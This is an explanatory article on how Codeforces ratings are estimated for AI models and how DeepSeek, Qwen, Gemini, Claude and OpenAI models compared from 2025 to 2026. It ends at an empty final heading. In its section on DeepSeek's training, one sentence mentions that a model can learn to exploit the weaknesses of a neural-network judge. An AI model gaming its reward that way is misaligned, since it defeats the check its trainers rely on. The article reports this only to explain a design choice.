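# Competitive programming results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude and other non-OpenAI models

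## How a Codeforces rating is calculated for an AI model

In competitive programming, people write short programs that solve algorithmic problems against the clock. A judging system runs each program on a set of tests and accepts it only if every output is correct and the program stays within time and memory limits. The website Codeforces hosts some of the best-known contests and gives every regular contestant a rating, which rises after a good placing and falls after a bad one. AI laboratories now report Codeforces ratings for their language models, especially reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a rating of 2,029 for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Since then, people have used such ratings as evidence of how closely other laboratories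 follow OpenAI. The strength of that evidence depends first on how a rating is calculated for a model that never entered a contest.

Codeforces forbids AI models from entering its contests. Its *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) covers registered contestants in rated rounds and people who take part out of competition. A model's rating is therefore normally an estimate. The evaluator runs the model on problems from past contests and calculates which rating would fit the results. *Solvita* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for programming contests, states that its rating is such an estimate and not an official account rating.

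Other models' ratings are compared with OpenAI's. The company's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, which does no long reasoning; 1,258 for the early reasoning model o1-preview; and 1,673 for its successor, o1. OpenAI announced a rating of 2,727 for o3 in December 2024. The paper, published two months later, reports 2,724 for an early version and estimates that this would put o3 among the world's 200 best active contestants.

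### Contests, scores and problem ratings

The Codeforces rating is a version of the Elo system from chess, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into the probability that one beats the other. A contestant rated 200 points higher than another finishes ahead about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher about 90%. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) explains how the site extends this to a contest with thousands of entrants. The site calculates each contestant's expected place by adding 1 to the sum of the probabilities that each other contestant finishes ahead. After the contest, it takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, finds the rating at which that mean would have been the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway to it. It then applies a small correction against rating inflation.

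Codeforces contests come in four divisions, plus combined rounds. A contest can change the ratings only of participants within the limits below. The average problem ratings cover contests from May to November 2024 and come from *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Qwen team at Alibaba.

| Division | Contestants' ratings | Average problem rating |
|---|---|---|
| Div. 1 | 1,900 and above | 2,533 |
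| Div. 1 + 2 | all | 2,106 |
| Div. 2 | up to 2,100 (in many rounds 1,900) | 1,779 |
| Div. 3 | up to 1,600 | 1,436 |
| Div. 4 | up to 1,400 | 1,276 |

Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. It sets a problem's rating so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it during a typical round, and one rated 200 points higher has a 75% chance.

Speed counts for a lot in the placings. In Div. 1, Div. 2 and combined rounds each problem carries a fixed number of points, which shrinks by the minute. According to a guide to the scoring by the user djm03178, a problem worth x points, solved in minute t of a contest of d minutes after w wrong attempts, brings

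max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

points. Take a 1,000-point problem in a two-hour contest. A contestant who solves it after an hour, with one wrong attempt on the way, gets 710 points; one who submits the same two programs in the opening minute gets 950. Div. 3, Div. 4 and "educational" rounds use a variant of the rules of the ICPC, the university championship: the number of solved problems decides, and ties go to the contestant with the smaller penalty, which is t + 10w summed over the solved problems.

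Codeforces hides its tests from contestants. During a standard round it runs each program on a subset of them, the pretests, and runs the full set only afterwards, so a program that passes the pretests can still fail. Contestants can also submit inputs designed to make each other's programs fail, gaining 100 points if they succeed and losing 50 if they don't. Models in simulated contests don't do this, which is one small difference from real contests.

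### Placing the model in a past contest

The most common method places the model in the final standings of a contest that humans have already finished. Many later papers copied the version by Quan and colleagues, who took 54 contests with 387 problems and asked each model for a C++ solution, allowing up to eight attempts per problem. A bot submitted the programs to Codeforces, which ran them on its official machines against the official hidden tests. Codeforces also has special checkers that accept any valid answer where a problem has several, and 30 problems in a random sample of 100 needed one. Quan and colleagues then computed the score that the results would have earned, assuming that every submission arrived within the first minute, so that only wrong attempts lowered the score.

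That score gives the model a rank m among the n human contestants, somewhere between 1 and n + 1. The rating r is then the solution of

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ is the rating of human i and the sum runs over all n humans. Each term is the probability that human i finishes ahead of someone with rating r. The sum falls steadily as r rises, so a computer can find the answer by repeated halving of an interval. The last step is to average over the contests. For most models the results of single contests scatter with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because one more solved problem can move a model past hundreds of people; over 54 contests the uncertainty of the mean shrinks to about 50.

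This differs from Codeforces' own method, which carries a rating over from one contest to the next. Quan and colleagues argue that both methods give the same expected value and that theirs is steadier. Their proof treats the site's rule as a plain half-step towards the latest result and leaves out the geometric mean, so the equivalence is only approximate. Their method is steadier because an average over k contests fluctuates less as k grows, while a rating that always moves halfway to the latest result keeps fluctuating.

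Suppose, for example, that five humans rated 1200, 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000 took part, and the model came second. At r = 1712, the five probabilities are 0.050, 0.142, 0.344, 0.624 and 0.840. They add up to 2, the model's rank, so the equation as printed gives the model a rating of about 1712.

But second place means that only one human finished ahead. The sum gives the expected number of humans ahead, so the expected rank is that sum plus 1. Codeforces adds this 1 when it calculates expected place, though MikeMirzayanov left it out of the English version of the post at first and inserted it a few days later. With the 1 included, the five probabilities have to add up to 1, which raises r by some 250 points to about 1,961. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden choices in such evaluations, prints the equation in the same uncorrected form. A printed equation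 doesn't show whether anyone's code has the same error.

The correction hardly matters in the middle of a large field. If 2,000 humans all have ratings close to the model's, a difference of one place shifts the model's calculated rating by about a third of a point. Near the top, the correction matters however many people take part. At rank m, it changes the rating by at least 400 · log₁₀(m/(m − 1)) points, which is 18 points at tenth place and 120 at second.

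The correct equation has no finite solution for a contestant who finishes first. The probabilities would have to add up to zero, which no finite rating allows, since a contestant who beats everybody could be better than the runner-up by any margin. The uncorrected equation does give a rating, but it depends heavily on the size of the field. First place gives about 2,800 against 100 humans rated 2,000 each, and about 3,200 against 1,000 such humans. This has become a practical problem as models have improved. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of an open-weight model from the Chinese company StepFun, warns that the best models now do so well in Div. 2 contests that their ratings there may be statistical outliers.

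OpenAI used a similar method. It also ranked the model in past contests, but then chose the single rating that made all the observed ranks most likely, weighting the contests so that those with many entrants did not dominate. To check the procedure, OpenAI's researchers applied it to human contestants and recovered their known ratings.

### Fitting a rating to the problems

The second method does without the standings. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark that former olympiad medallists helped to build, treat each problem as an opponent whose strength is its rating dᵢ. A model with rating r solves problem i with probability

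πᵢ(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((dᵢ − r)/400))

and the evaluator records yᵢ = 1 if the model solved it and yᵢ = 0 if it did not. The estimate is the r that maximises

Σ [yᵢ ln πᵢ(r) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − πᵢ(r))] − (r − μ₀)² / 2σ₀²

The sum measures how well a rating r explains the pattern of successes and failures. The last term is a Bayesian prior, an assumption made in advance that the rating lies around μ₀ with a spread of σ₀. It pulls the estimate slightly towards μ₀ and has less influence as the number of problems grows. The more sharply the whole expression peaks at its maximum, the less uncertain the estimate is.

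Without the prior, the best r is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. If five problems are rated 1200, 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000, a model that solves four of them gets 1,961, the same rating as a contestant who beats four of the five humans with those ratings in the earlier example. A model that solves three gets 1,712. With only five problems, the standard error is about 200 points. A model that solves all five gets a finite rating only because of the prior.

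On a fixed set of problems, the rating depends only on how many a model solved, so three easy successes yield the same rating as three hard ones. The formula therefore ranks models that take the same test exactly as the number of solved problems would. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues recommend the method because it rewards hard problems more than a raw pass rate does, but it does so only when the models or topics being compared have problems of different difficulty.

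The method also leaves out speed, which its designers consider a merit. They estimate that assuming instant answers raises a model's rating by 200 to 300 points. Time still affects the calculation, though, because problem ratings come from humans who were working against the clock. A model without a time limit therefore gets credit for difficulty that came partly from time pressure. A Codeforces post by raoxj (2024), *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, points out that the same problem can get a higher rating late in a combined round than early in a Div. 1 round, because fewer people reach it with enough time left.

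### What the evaluator decides

Neither method fixes a rating by itself. The table compares four evaluations on the points where they differ most.

| Evaluation | Contests | Attempts per problem | Time | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 54, none of them pure Div. 1 | 8 | all answers in the first minute | official, through the site |
| OpenAI's paper | 12, Div. 1 and combined | 10 | median score of comparable humans | full set, run by OpenAI |
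| Zheng, Cheng and colleagues | recent problems from all divisions | 1 in the main results | left out | official |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 53 problems from Div. 2 | 8 | all answers at the start | home-made |

Evaluators first choose the contests, preferring recent ones to avoid contamination, where the problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. The division also affects the rating. Quan and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's o1-mini range from 1,197 in combined rounds to 1,906 in Div. 3. They excluded pure Div. 1 rounds because most models of 2024 failed even the easiest problems there.

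What counts as an attempt also varies. Quan and colleagues counted each of the model's eight answers as an attempt. OpenAI had o3 write 1,162 programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose the ten to submit. On one problem rated 2,300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, yet the first one submitted passed. Ten attempts selected this way are far more likely to include a correct program than ten random answers, but they require far more computation.

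A model differs most from a person in how quickly it solves problems. raoxj calculated how well a model that answers correctly at once would have to do to earn the 2,727 announced for o3. In pure Div. 1 rounds, it would have to solve every problem rated 1,600 to 1,700 and 60% to 80% of those rated 2,100 to 2,400. raoxj grants that this is impressive, but it is much less than an even chance of solving problems rated 2,700. raoxj had to guess how o3 was scored, because OpenAI had not yet published its method. OpenAI later explained that, for each solved problem, it gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved it with the same number of failed attempts, which removes much of the advantage of speed. OpenAI adds that o3's real thinking time, on a large enough cluster, would have produced a higher rating.

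Evaluators write their own tests because the official ones are hidden and submitting thousands of programs puts a load on the site. These tests tend to favour the model because they let wrong or slow programs through. Quan and colleagues cite CodeContests, an older collection of Codeforces problems, where programs that passed every available test were still wrong in about 4% of cases and too slow in about 42%. Zheng, Dong and colleagues had a language model write most of their 13,691 tests and discarded 111 problems whose answers they could not check reliably.

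Evaluators also decide whether a model may use tools. If it can run code, it can compile its program, test it on the sample inputs and compare its output with that of a slow but reliable solution before submitting. OpenAI's o3 did all of this, while Zheng, Cheng and colleagues allowed no tools. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from Nvidia, gives results with and without Python.

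The last choice is the order of the attempts, which Zheng, Dong and colleagues found can move a rating by hundreds of points in a single contest. Suppose a model produces eight programs for a problem and three are correct. The penalty ranges from zero, if a correct program goes first, to 250 points, if the five wrong ones do. That maximum is a quarter of the value of a 1,000-point problem. Averaged over all possible orders, the penalty is about 63 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the report on that model's predecessors, uses an expected penalty instead of one particular order. Other reports do not mention the order.

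### Percentiles

Laboratories often convert a rating into a percentile, the share of human contestants rated below it. The percentile also depends on which contestants are counted. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, but the table that Quan and colleagues compiled from public user ratings in November 2024 puts a rating of 806 at the 31st.

The two scales agree better at higher ratings. OpenAI places o1-preview at the 62nd percentile and o1 at the 89th, and in the other table the same ratings fall at the 63rd and 92nd. The scales probably differ more at low ratings because of how Codeforces treats beginners. Users commenting under MikeMirzayanov's first post on ratings report totals of 423 and 443 after a single contest, and explain that newcomers receive bonus points over their first six contests. A count that includes everyone who tried one or two contests and left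 will include many very low ratings, and in Quan and colleagues' table 14% of users are rated 437 or lower. OpenAI compared its models with the site's leaderboard of active participants, which would include fewer such accounts.

Near the top of the rankings, a difference of two or three percentiles can double the number of people ahead. OpenAI placed 2,092, the rating of a version of o1 with extra training for contests, at the 96th percentile, meaning 4% of contestants had higher ratings. According to the November 2024 table, fewer than 2% did.

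## What laboratories reported, from DeepSeek-R1 to the models of 2026

Just before DeepSeek-R1 was released, open-weight models were weak at contest programming. Quan and colleagues tested 30 of them, and the best was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with a rating of 1,261. All the others were rated below 700, and most struggled even with the easiest problems. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini reached 1,578 on the same contests.

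DeepSeek-V3, which preceded R1, does no long reasoning but did fairly well in DeepSeek's own tests. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it at the 51.6th percentile on Codeforces, against 23.6 for GPT-4o and 20.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, DeepSeek's paper on R1 raised V3's figure to 58.7 and gave the same figures as before for the other two models.

### DeepSeek-R1's 2,029

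Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the test only briefly in *DeepSeek-R1*. They took the problems from ten Div. 2 contests, had experts write the test cases, and sampled 16 answers per problem. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) long, including the reasoning. They then calculated an expected rating from the results. Their table also gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that draws mainly on two other programming sites, LeetCode and AtCoder.

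| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | 20.3 | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 759 | 23.6 | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,134 | 58.7 | 36.2% |
| o1-mini | 1,820 | 93.4 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,029 | 96.3 | 65.9% |
| o1 (version of 17 December 2024) | 2,061 | 96.6 | 63.4% |

The 32-point gap between R1 and o1 means little, because the two numbers come from different tests. DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's model from mainland China, so it took o1's results from OpenAI's own reports. o1-mini, the other OpenAI reasoning model in the table, scores 242 points higher there than it did with Quan and colleagues, which suggests that DeepSeek's test was lenient. But OpenAI's paper of February 2025 gives o1 only 1,673, perhaps for an earlier version. R1 was either somewhat behind o1 or well ahead of it, depending on which figures are compared.

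Div. 2 contests are also a poor place to measure a model at 2,029, which meets few rated opponents of its own strength there.

### How training produced the skill

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Contest problems suit this method because a computer can check a program automatically by running it on a set of tests. DeepSeek used about 17,000 such problems, along with questions in mathematics, science and logic. It avoided using a neural network to judge the answers to these questions, because a model can learn during training to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

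For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the training algorithm computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive A become more probable and answers with a negative A less so. Suppose four of 16 programs pass all tests and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct program gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. (A second reward, for keeping to the required format, is left out here.)

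DeepSeek first applied this directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, producing R1-Zero without giving it examples of how to reason. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it learned to check and revise its work. R1 is a separate model, trained from the same base in several stages.

| Version | What the stage added | Rating | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
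|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 1,444 | 50.0% |
| R1-Dev1 | thousands of worked examples, many from R1-Zero's edited answers | 1,534 | 57.5% |
| R1-Dev2 | reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 1,687 | 63.5% |
| R1-Dev3 | about 800,000 further examples, a quarter of them not about reasoning | 1,746 | 64.6% |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 2,029 | 65.9% |

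The last row is odd because the Codeforces rating rose sharply while LiveCodeBench barely changed. In the final stage, the rating rose by 283 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.3 percentage points. Between Dev2 and Dev3, a similar LiveCodeBench gain of 1.1 percentage points came with a rating gain of only 59 points. With 283 more rating points, a model should have an 84% chance of solving a problem that it previously had a 50% chance of solving, yet the success rate on LiveCodeBench's hard problems rose only from 33.2% to 34.4%. Guo and colleagues call the last stage's improvements in code and mathematics marginal.

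Chance may explain part of the jump. Quan and colleagues found that results from single contests scatter by 300 to 500 points. An average over ten contests would be uncertain by roughly 95 to 160 points, although some of that uncertainty cancels when two versions are tested on the same contests. Without the final stage's jump, DeepSeek would have reported a rating of about 1,750, and R1 would have seemed much less comparable to o1.

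### The same model on harder contests

In May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1. DeepSeek's model card lists a rating of 1,930 for the update and 1,530 for the first R1 under "Codeforces-Div1". NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025) reproduces the card with its settings, which were 16 answers per problem and up to 64,000 tokens per answer. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* also attributes the figures to DeepSeek's official card.

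DeepSeek reported two ratings for the original R1, 2,029 on Div. 2 contests and 1,530 on Div. 1, even though the harder test allowed about twice as much text. The 499-point gap is larger than most differences between rival models in 2025. R1-0528 was rated 1,930 on Div. 1, 400 points above the original, but comparing that rating with the older 2,029 from Div. 2 would wrongly suggest that the update had made the model worse. Its LiveCodeBench score also rose, from 63.5% to 73.3%.

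The Div. 1 figure is also the fairer one to compare with OpenAI's o3, whose 2,724 rating came from Div. 1 and combined rounds. By that measure, R1 came close to the model OpenAI was selling at the time but was some 1,200 points behind o3, which OpenAI had announced a month before R1 appeared. However, o3 also had the advantage of choosing its ten submissions from more than a thousand programs.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and Claude

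The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google's competitor Alibaba, lists a Codeforces rating of 2,001 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, just below the 2,056 of Alibaba's own open-weight flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B. It lists o1 at 1,891. The Qwen team used the method of Quan and colleagues. Ratings from such a test are uncertain by about 50 points, so the order of Gemini and Qwen3 could easily be reversed.

Alibaba's Qwen team most likely copied some of the numbers in that row from DeepSeek and measured others itself. The ratings of 2,029 for R1 and 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3 are exactly those from DeepSeek's ten Div. 2 contests. Two smaller DeepSeek models also have unchanged ratings, but a third has 1,574 instead of DeepSeek's 1,481. The percentiles differ too, with 2,029 at 98.1 in Alibaba's table and at 96.3 in DeepSeek's.

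Qwen3 shows most clearly how much long reasoning contributes, because users can switch that reasoning off. When they do, the flagship model's Codeforces rating drops from 2,056 to 1,387.

Claude hardly appears in these comparisons. The Codeforces rating of 717 that DeepSeek reported is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did no long reasoning, so it is little evidence of how later versions would perform. DeepSeek's 2026 reports give no Codeforces results for Claude Opus 4.6 or Opus 5. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek reports 88.8% for Opus 4.6, 91.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.5% for its own best model at the time. Claude's score is close to the others, but it can't be converted into a Codeforces rating.

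### Small models

DeepSeek also showed that much smaller models can learn this skill through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a Codeforces rating of 954, higher than the ratings DeepSeek reported for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 1,189, 1,481 and 1,691.

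At this size, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning solved 40.2% of LiveCodeBench, against 57.2% for the distilled model of the same size. DeepCoder-14B combines the two methods by adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model, and has a reported rating of 1,936.

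The Qwen team trained its small models in a similar way, first on answers from larger Qwen models and then to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each next token. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, reached a rating of 1,671, about the same as o1's in OpenAI's paper, though the tests were different. Qwen3-8B reached 1,785 and the larger Qwen3-14B 1,766, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, reached 1,974.

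Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, skill at competitive programming could spread beyond a few laboratories. Anyone with a server large enough for the model's 671 billion parameters could use it to generate training examples. DeepSeek also published the distilled models, which need far less hardware.

### DeepSeek-V4 against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

By 2026 reported ratings had passed 3,000. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a rating of 3,206 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, when it reasons at its maximum length. The paper also reports ratings of 3,168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3,052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models, on DeepSeek's internal benchmark. DeepSeek says this is the first time an open model has matched a closed one on the task, and that V4-Pro would rank 23rd among the humans on the Codeforces leaderboard.

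DeepSeek describes this test in far more detail than the one for R1. The test used 114 problems from 14 Div. 1 contests held between May and November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem. DeepSeek drew ten at random and arranged them in random order, as if the model had submitted them one after another. Each solved problem received the median score of comparable humans, the rule OpenAI used for o3, and DeepSeek averaged the results over all possible selections and orders. Unlike o3, V4-Pro had no program to pick its most promising answers.

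The lead of 38 points over GPT-5.4 is still too small to mean anything. If results vary from contest to contest as much as they did for Quan and colleagues, the average over 14 contests is uncertain by 80 to 130 points. Reasoning length makes a much bigger difference, since V4-Pro falls to 2,919 at the next lower setting. DeepSeek also ran the test for its competitors, on a benchmark it had built and could use while developing its own model. All the contests took place at least five months before V4-Pro's release in April 2026, so their problems and solutions may have entered the training data of any of the three models.

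The newest figure, 3,471, is higher still. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports it for the model of that name, which was released in September 2026 and has 552 billion parameters in its main network. In the same table, V4-Pro rises from 3,206 to 3,348 and the smaller V4-Flash from 3,052 to 3,289. Both models were updated between the two reports, on 12 August and 31 July respectively, according to LM Market Cap's *R1 0528*, an aggregator's page. V4-Pro's scores on other benchmarks also rose, which suggests that the model itself improved, but DeepSeek may have changed the test as well.

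### How far open weights trailed

The table puts the main figures in order of date. In its second-last column, "CodeElo" stands for the benchmark of Quan and colleagues.

| Model | Date | Rating | Measured by | Contests | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Nov 2024 | 1,261 | Alibaba | CodeElo | yes |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 2,061 | OpenAI | not given by DeepSeek | no |
| o3, early version | Dec 2024 | 2,724 | OpenAI | 12, Div. 1 and combined | no |
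| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 2,029 | DeepSeek | 10, Div. 2 | yes |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | Jan 2025 | 1,691 | DeepSeek | 10, Div. 2 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 2,001 | Alibaba | CodeElo | no |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 2,056 | Alibaba | CodeElo | yes |
| Qwen3-4B | Apr 2025 | 1,671 | Alibaba | CodeElo | yes |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 1,930 | DeepSeek | Div. 1 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Feb 2026 | 3,455 | unclear | unclear | no |
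| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | 3,168 | DeepSeek | 14, Div. 1 | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 3,206 | DeepSeek | 14, Div. 1 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | 3,471 | DeepSeek | internal benchmark | yes |

At face value, the lag behind o1 was about one month, since R1 followed the December version in January. The lag behind o3 was much longer. R1-0528 was still almost 800 points short five months after OpenAI announced o3. V4-Pro was clearly past o3's figure in April 2026, 16 months after the announcement, though another open model may have got there earlier. At about 3,200, V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.4 by a few months at most. Aggregator sites list 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that uses extra computation on each answer. V4.1-Flash passed that number seven months later.

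The comparison with GPT-5.4 is the most trustworthy because it is the only one that rests on a single test. It also fits DeepSeek's more cautious estimate that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in overall reasoning. The estimate for o1 could shift by many months because R1's rating depends heavily on the division. The limit for o3 also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025, and counting from the release cuts the limit to 12 months.

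The 16-point gap between V4.1-Flash and Deep Think is too small to rank the two models, because finishing second instead of third in two of 14 contests would raise the average by at least 17 points. A direct comparison on DeepSeek's benchmark would be more useful, but DeepSeek's September table has no Codeforces ratings for the closed models it covers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

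## What independent tests found for the same models

DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves measured most of the ratings above, using contests they chose. LiveCodeBench Pro, which came out in June 2025, gives every model the same test. Researchers, most of them at North American universities, collected its 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI (the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students) and other contests while the contests were running, before solutions appeared online.

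Zheng, Cheng and colleagues call a problem easy if its rating is at most 2,000, medium up to 3,000, and hard above that. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
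| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1,777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1,442 |
| R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters | 33.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 999 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maximum reasoning | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 16.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 804 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 617 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 557 |

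All the easy and medium percentages are multiples of 1/71, so these columns probably cover 71 problems per tier rather than the full 584. If so, R1 solved 40 easy problems and seven medium ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26 easy and one medium.

R1 is 550 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro here, although it was slightly ahead in Alibaba's table. It is also 335 points behind o3-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as R1. R1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 450 points, at about an eighth of the cost per problem. With maximum reasoning, Claude matched a distilled version of R1 that anyone can download.

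However, Gemini's rating of 1,992 looks too high. Gemini solved 68 of the easy and medium problems and o3-mini solved 67, yet their ratings differ by 215 points. On a fixed set of problems, this rating method depends only on the number solved, so the ratings must come from a different set than the percentages. The paper also breaks the ratings down by type of contest. Gemini's range from 1,402 to 1,838, so its overall rating should fall between those two. Google later listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,775 on the same benchmark, almost level with o3-mini. That figure reduces its lead over R1 to about 330 points.

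### Known techniques and fresh observations

The olympiad medallists on the team labelled each problem by the techniques it needs. Models did best where a known technique applies. For example, o4-mini-high earned a rating of 2,495 on problems that need a segment tree, a standard data structure for answering questions about stretches of a long list. It solved only 37% of these problems, but their average rating was 2,629. Its rating was only 1,923 on problems that need "two pointers", a simpler technique, even though it solved 75% of them, because they were much easier.

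Models did badly on problems that depend on one new observation. In one such problem, two players take turns removing a number from a list. Each number must be at least as large as the one removed before it, and a player who cannot move loses. The first player can force a win exactly when some number occurs an odd number of times. They remove one copy of the largest such number, then answer each of the opponent's moves by removing another copy of the number the opponent just removed. A contestant who sees this needs only a few lines of code. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the problem, although Codeforces rates it at only 900.

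Most models' ratings were below 1,500 on game theory and similar topics, and long reasoning helped little there. R1's rating in combinatorics was nearly 1,400 points above DeepSeek-V3's, but its gain in game theory was among its smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at game theory with reasoning than without it.

Human time pressure may explain part of the contrast, because segment-tree solutions take people a long time to write and models get credit for that difficulty. But it can't explain why a model fails a problem rated 900. In 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* still listed problems that require a construction or a guess at a hidden pattern among those that were hard for its model.

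### Later models and the hard tier

Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark built outside Google, rose quickly. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced the table that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In that table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2,439, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2,243 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1,418. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported 2,887 for the new model and 2,393 for GPT-5.2. Google chose which results to publish.

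Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 426 points above the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet but about 1,000 behind Gemini 3 Pro. Google's February table has no LiveCodeBench Pro rating for the newer Claude models, but they do well on the original LiveCodeBench, which is easier. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by an independent testing company, had Claude Fable 5.1 in first place in September 2026, with 90.5%. The top six models were within two percentage points of each other, so by then the test could barely separate them. Claude had caught up on problems of that difficulty, but the result doesn't show how it would do on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier.

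Nvidia published the most detailed comparison in March 2026, using two sets of LiveCodeBench Pro problems, one from January to April 2025 and the other from April to July 2025. The percentages are consistent with 17 problems in the hard tier of the first set and 13 in that of the second.

| Model | Open weights | Medium, first set | Medium, second set | Hard, first set | Hard, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
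| GPT-5.2 | no | 75.0% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 70.0% | 45.6% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | yes | 48.1% | 43.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | yes | 45.6% | 37.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | yes | 44.4% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | yes | 41.9% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (Nvidia) | yes | 39.2% | 27.6% | 0.7% | 0% |

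GPT-5.2 solved four of the 30 hard problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved two. The 0.7% for the last two models is one success in 136 attempts, eight at each of 17 problems. Nvidia's model solved three when it could run Python code. The best open-weight model was close to Gemini 3 Pro on the second set's medium problems but far behind on the first set's. The closed models were therefore still ahead in early 2026, though 30 hard problems are too few to measure by how much. The comparison predates DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek rated above GPT-5.4.

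Independent tests can also put a different model in the lead. Google's figures put Gemini 3 Pro 46 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench Pro. In Nvidia's simulation of 40 Codeforces contests, GPT-5.2 led by 150 points, 2,590 to 2,440. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a rating of 2,397 for Gemini 3 Pro on StepFun's Div. 2 problems. The share of those problems Gemini solved varied with the programming language, from 83.5% in C++ to 74.1% in Python.

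### Three ratings for DeepSeek-R1

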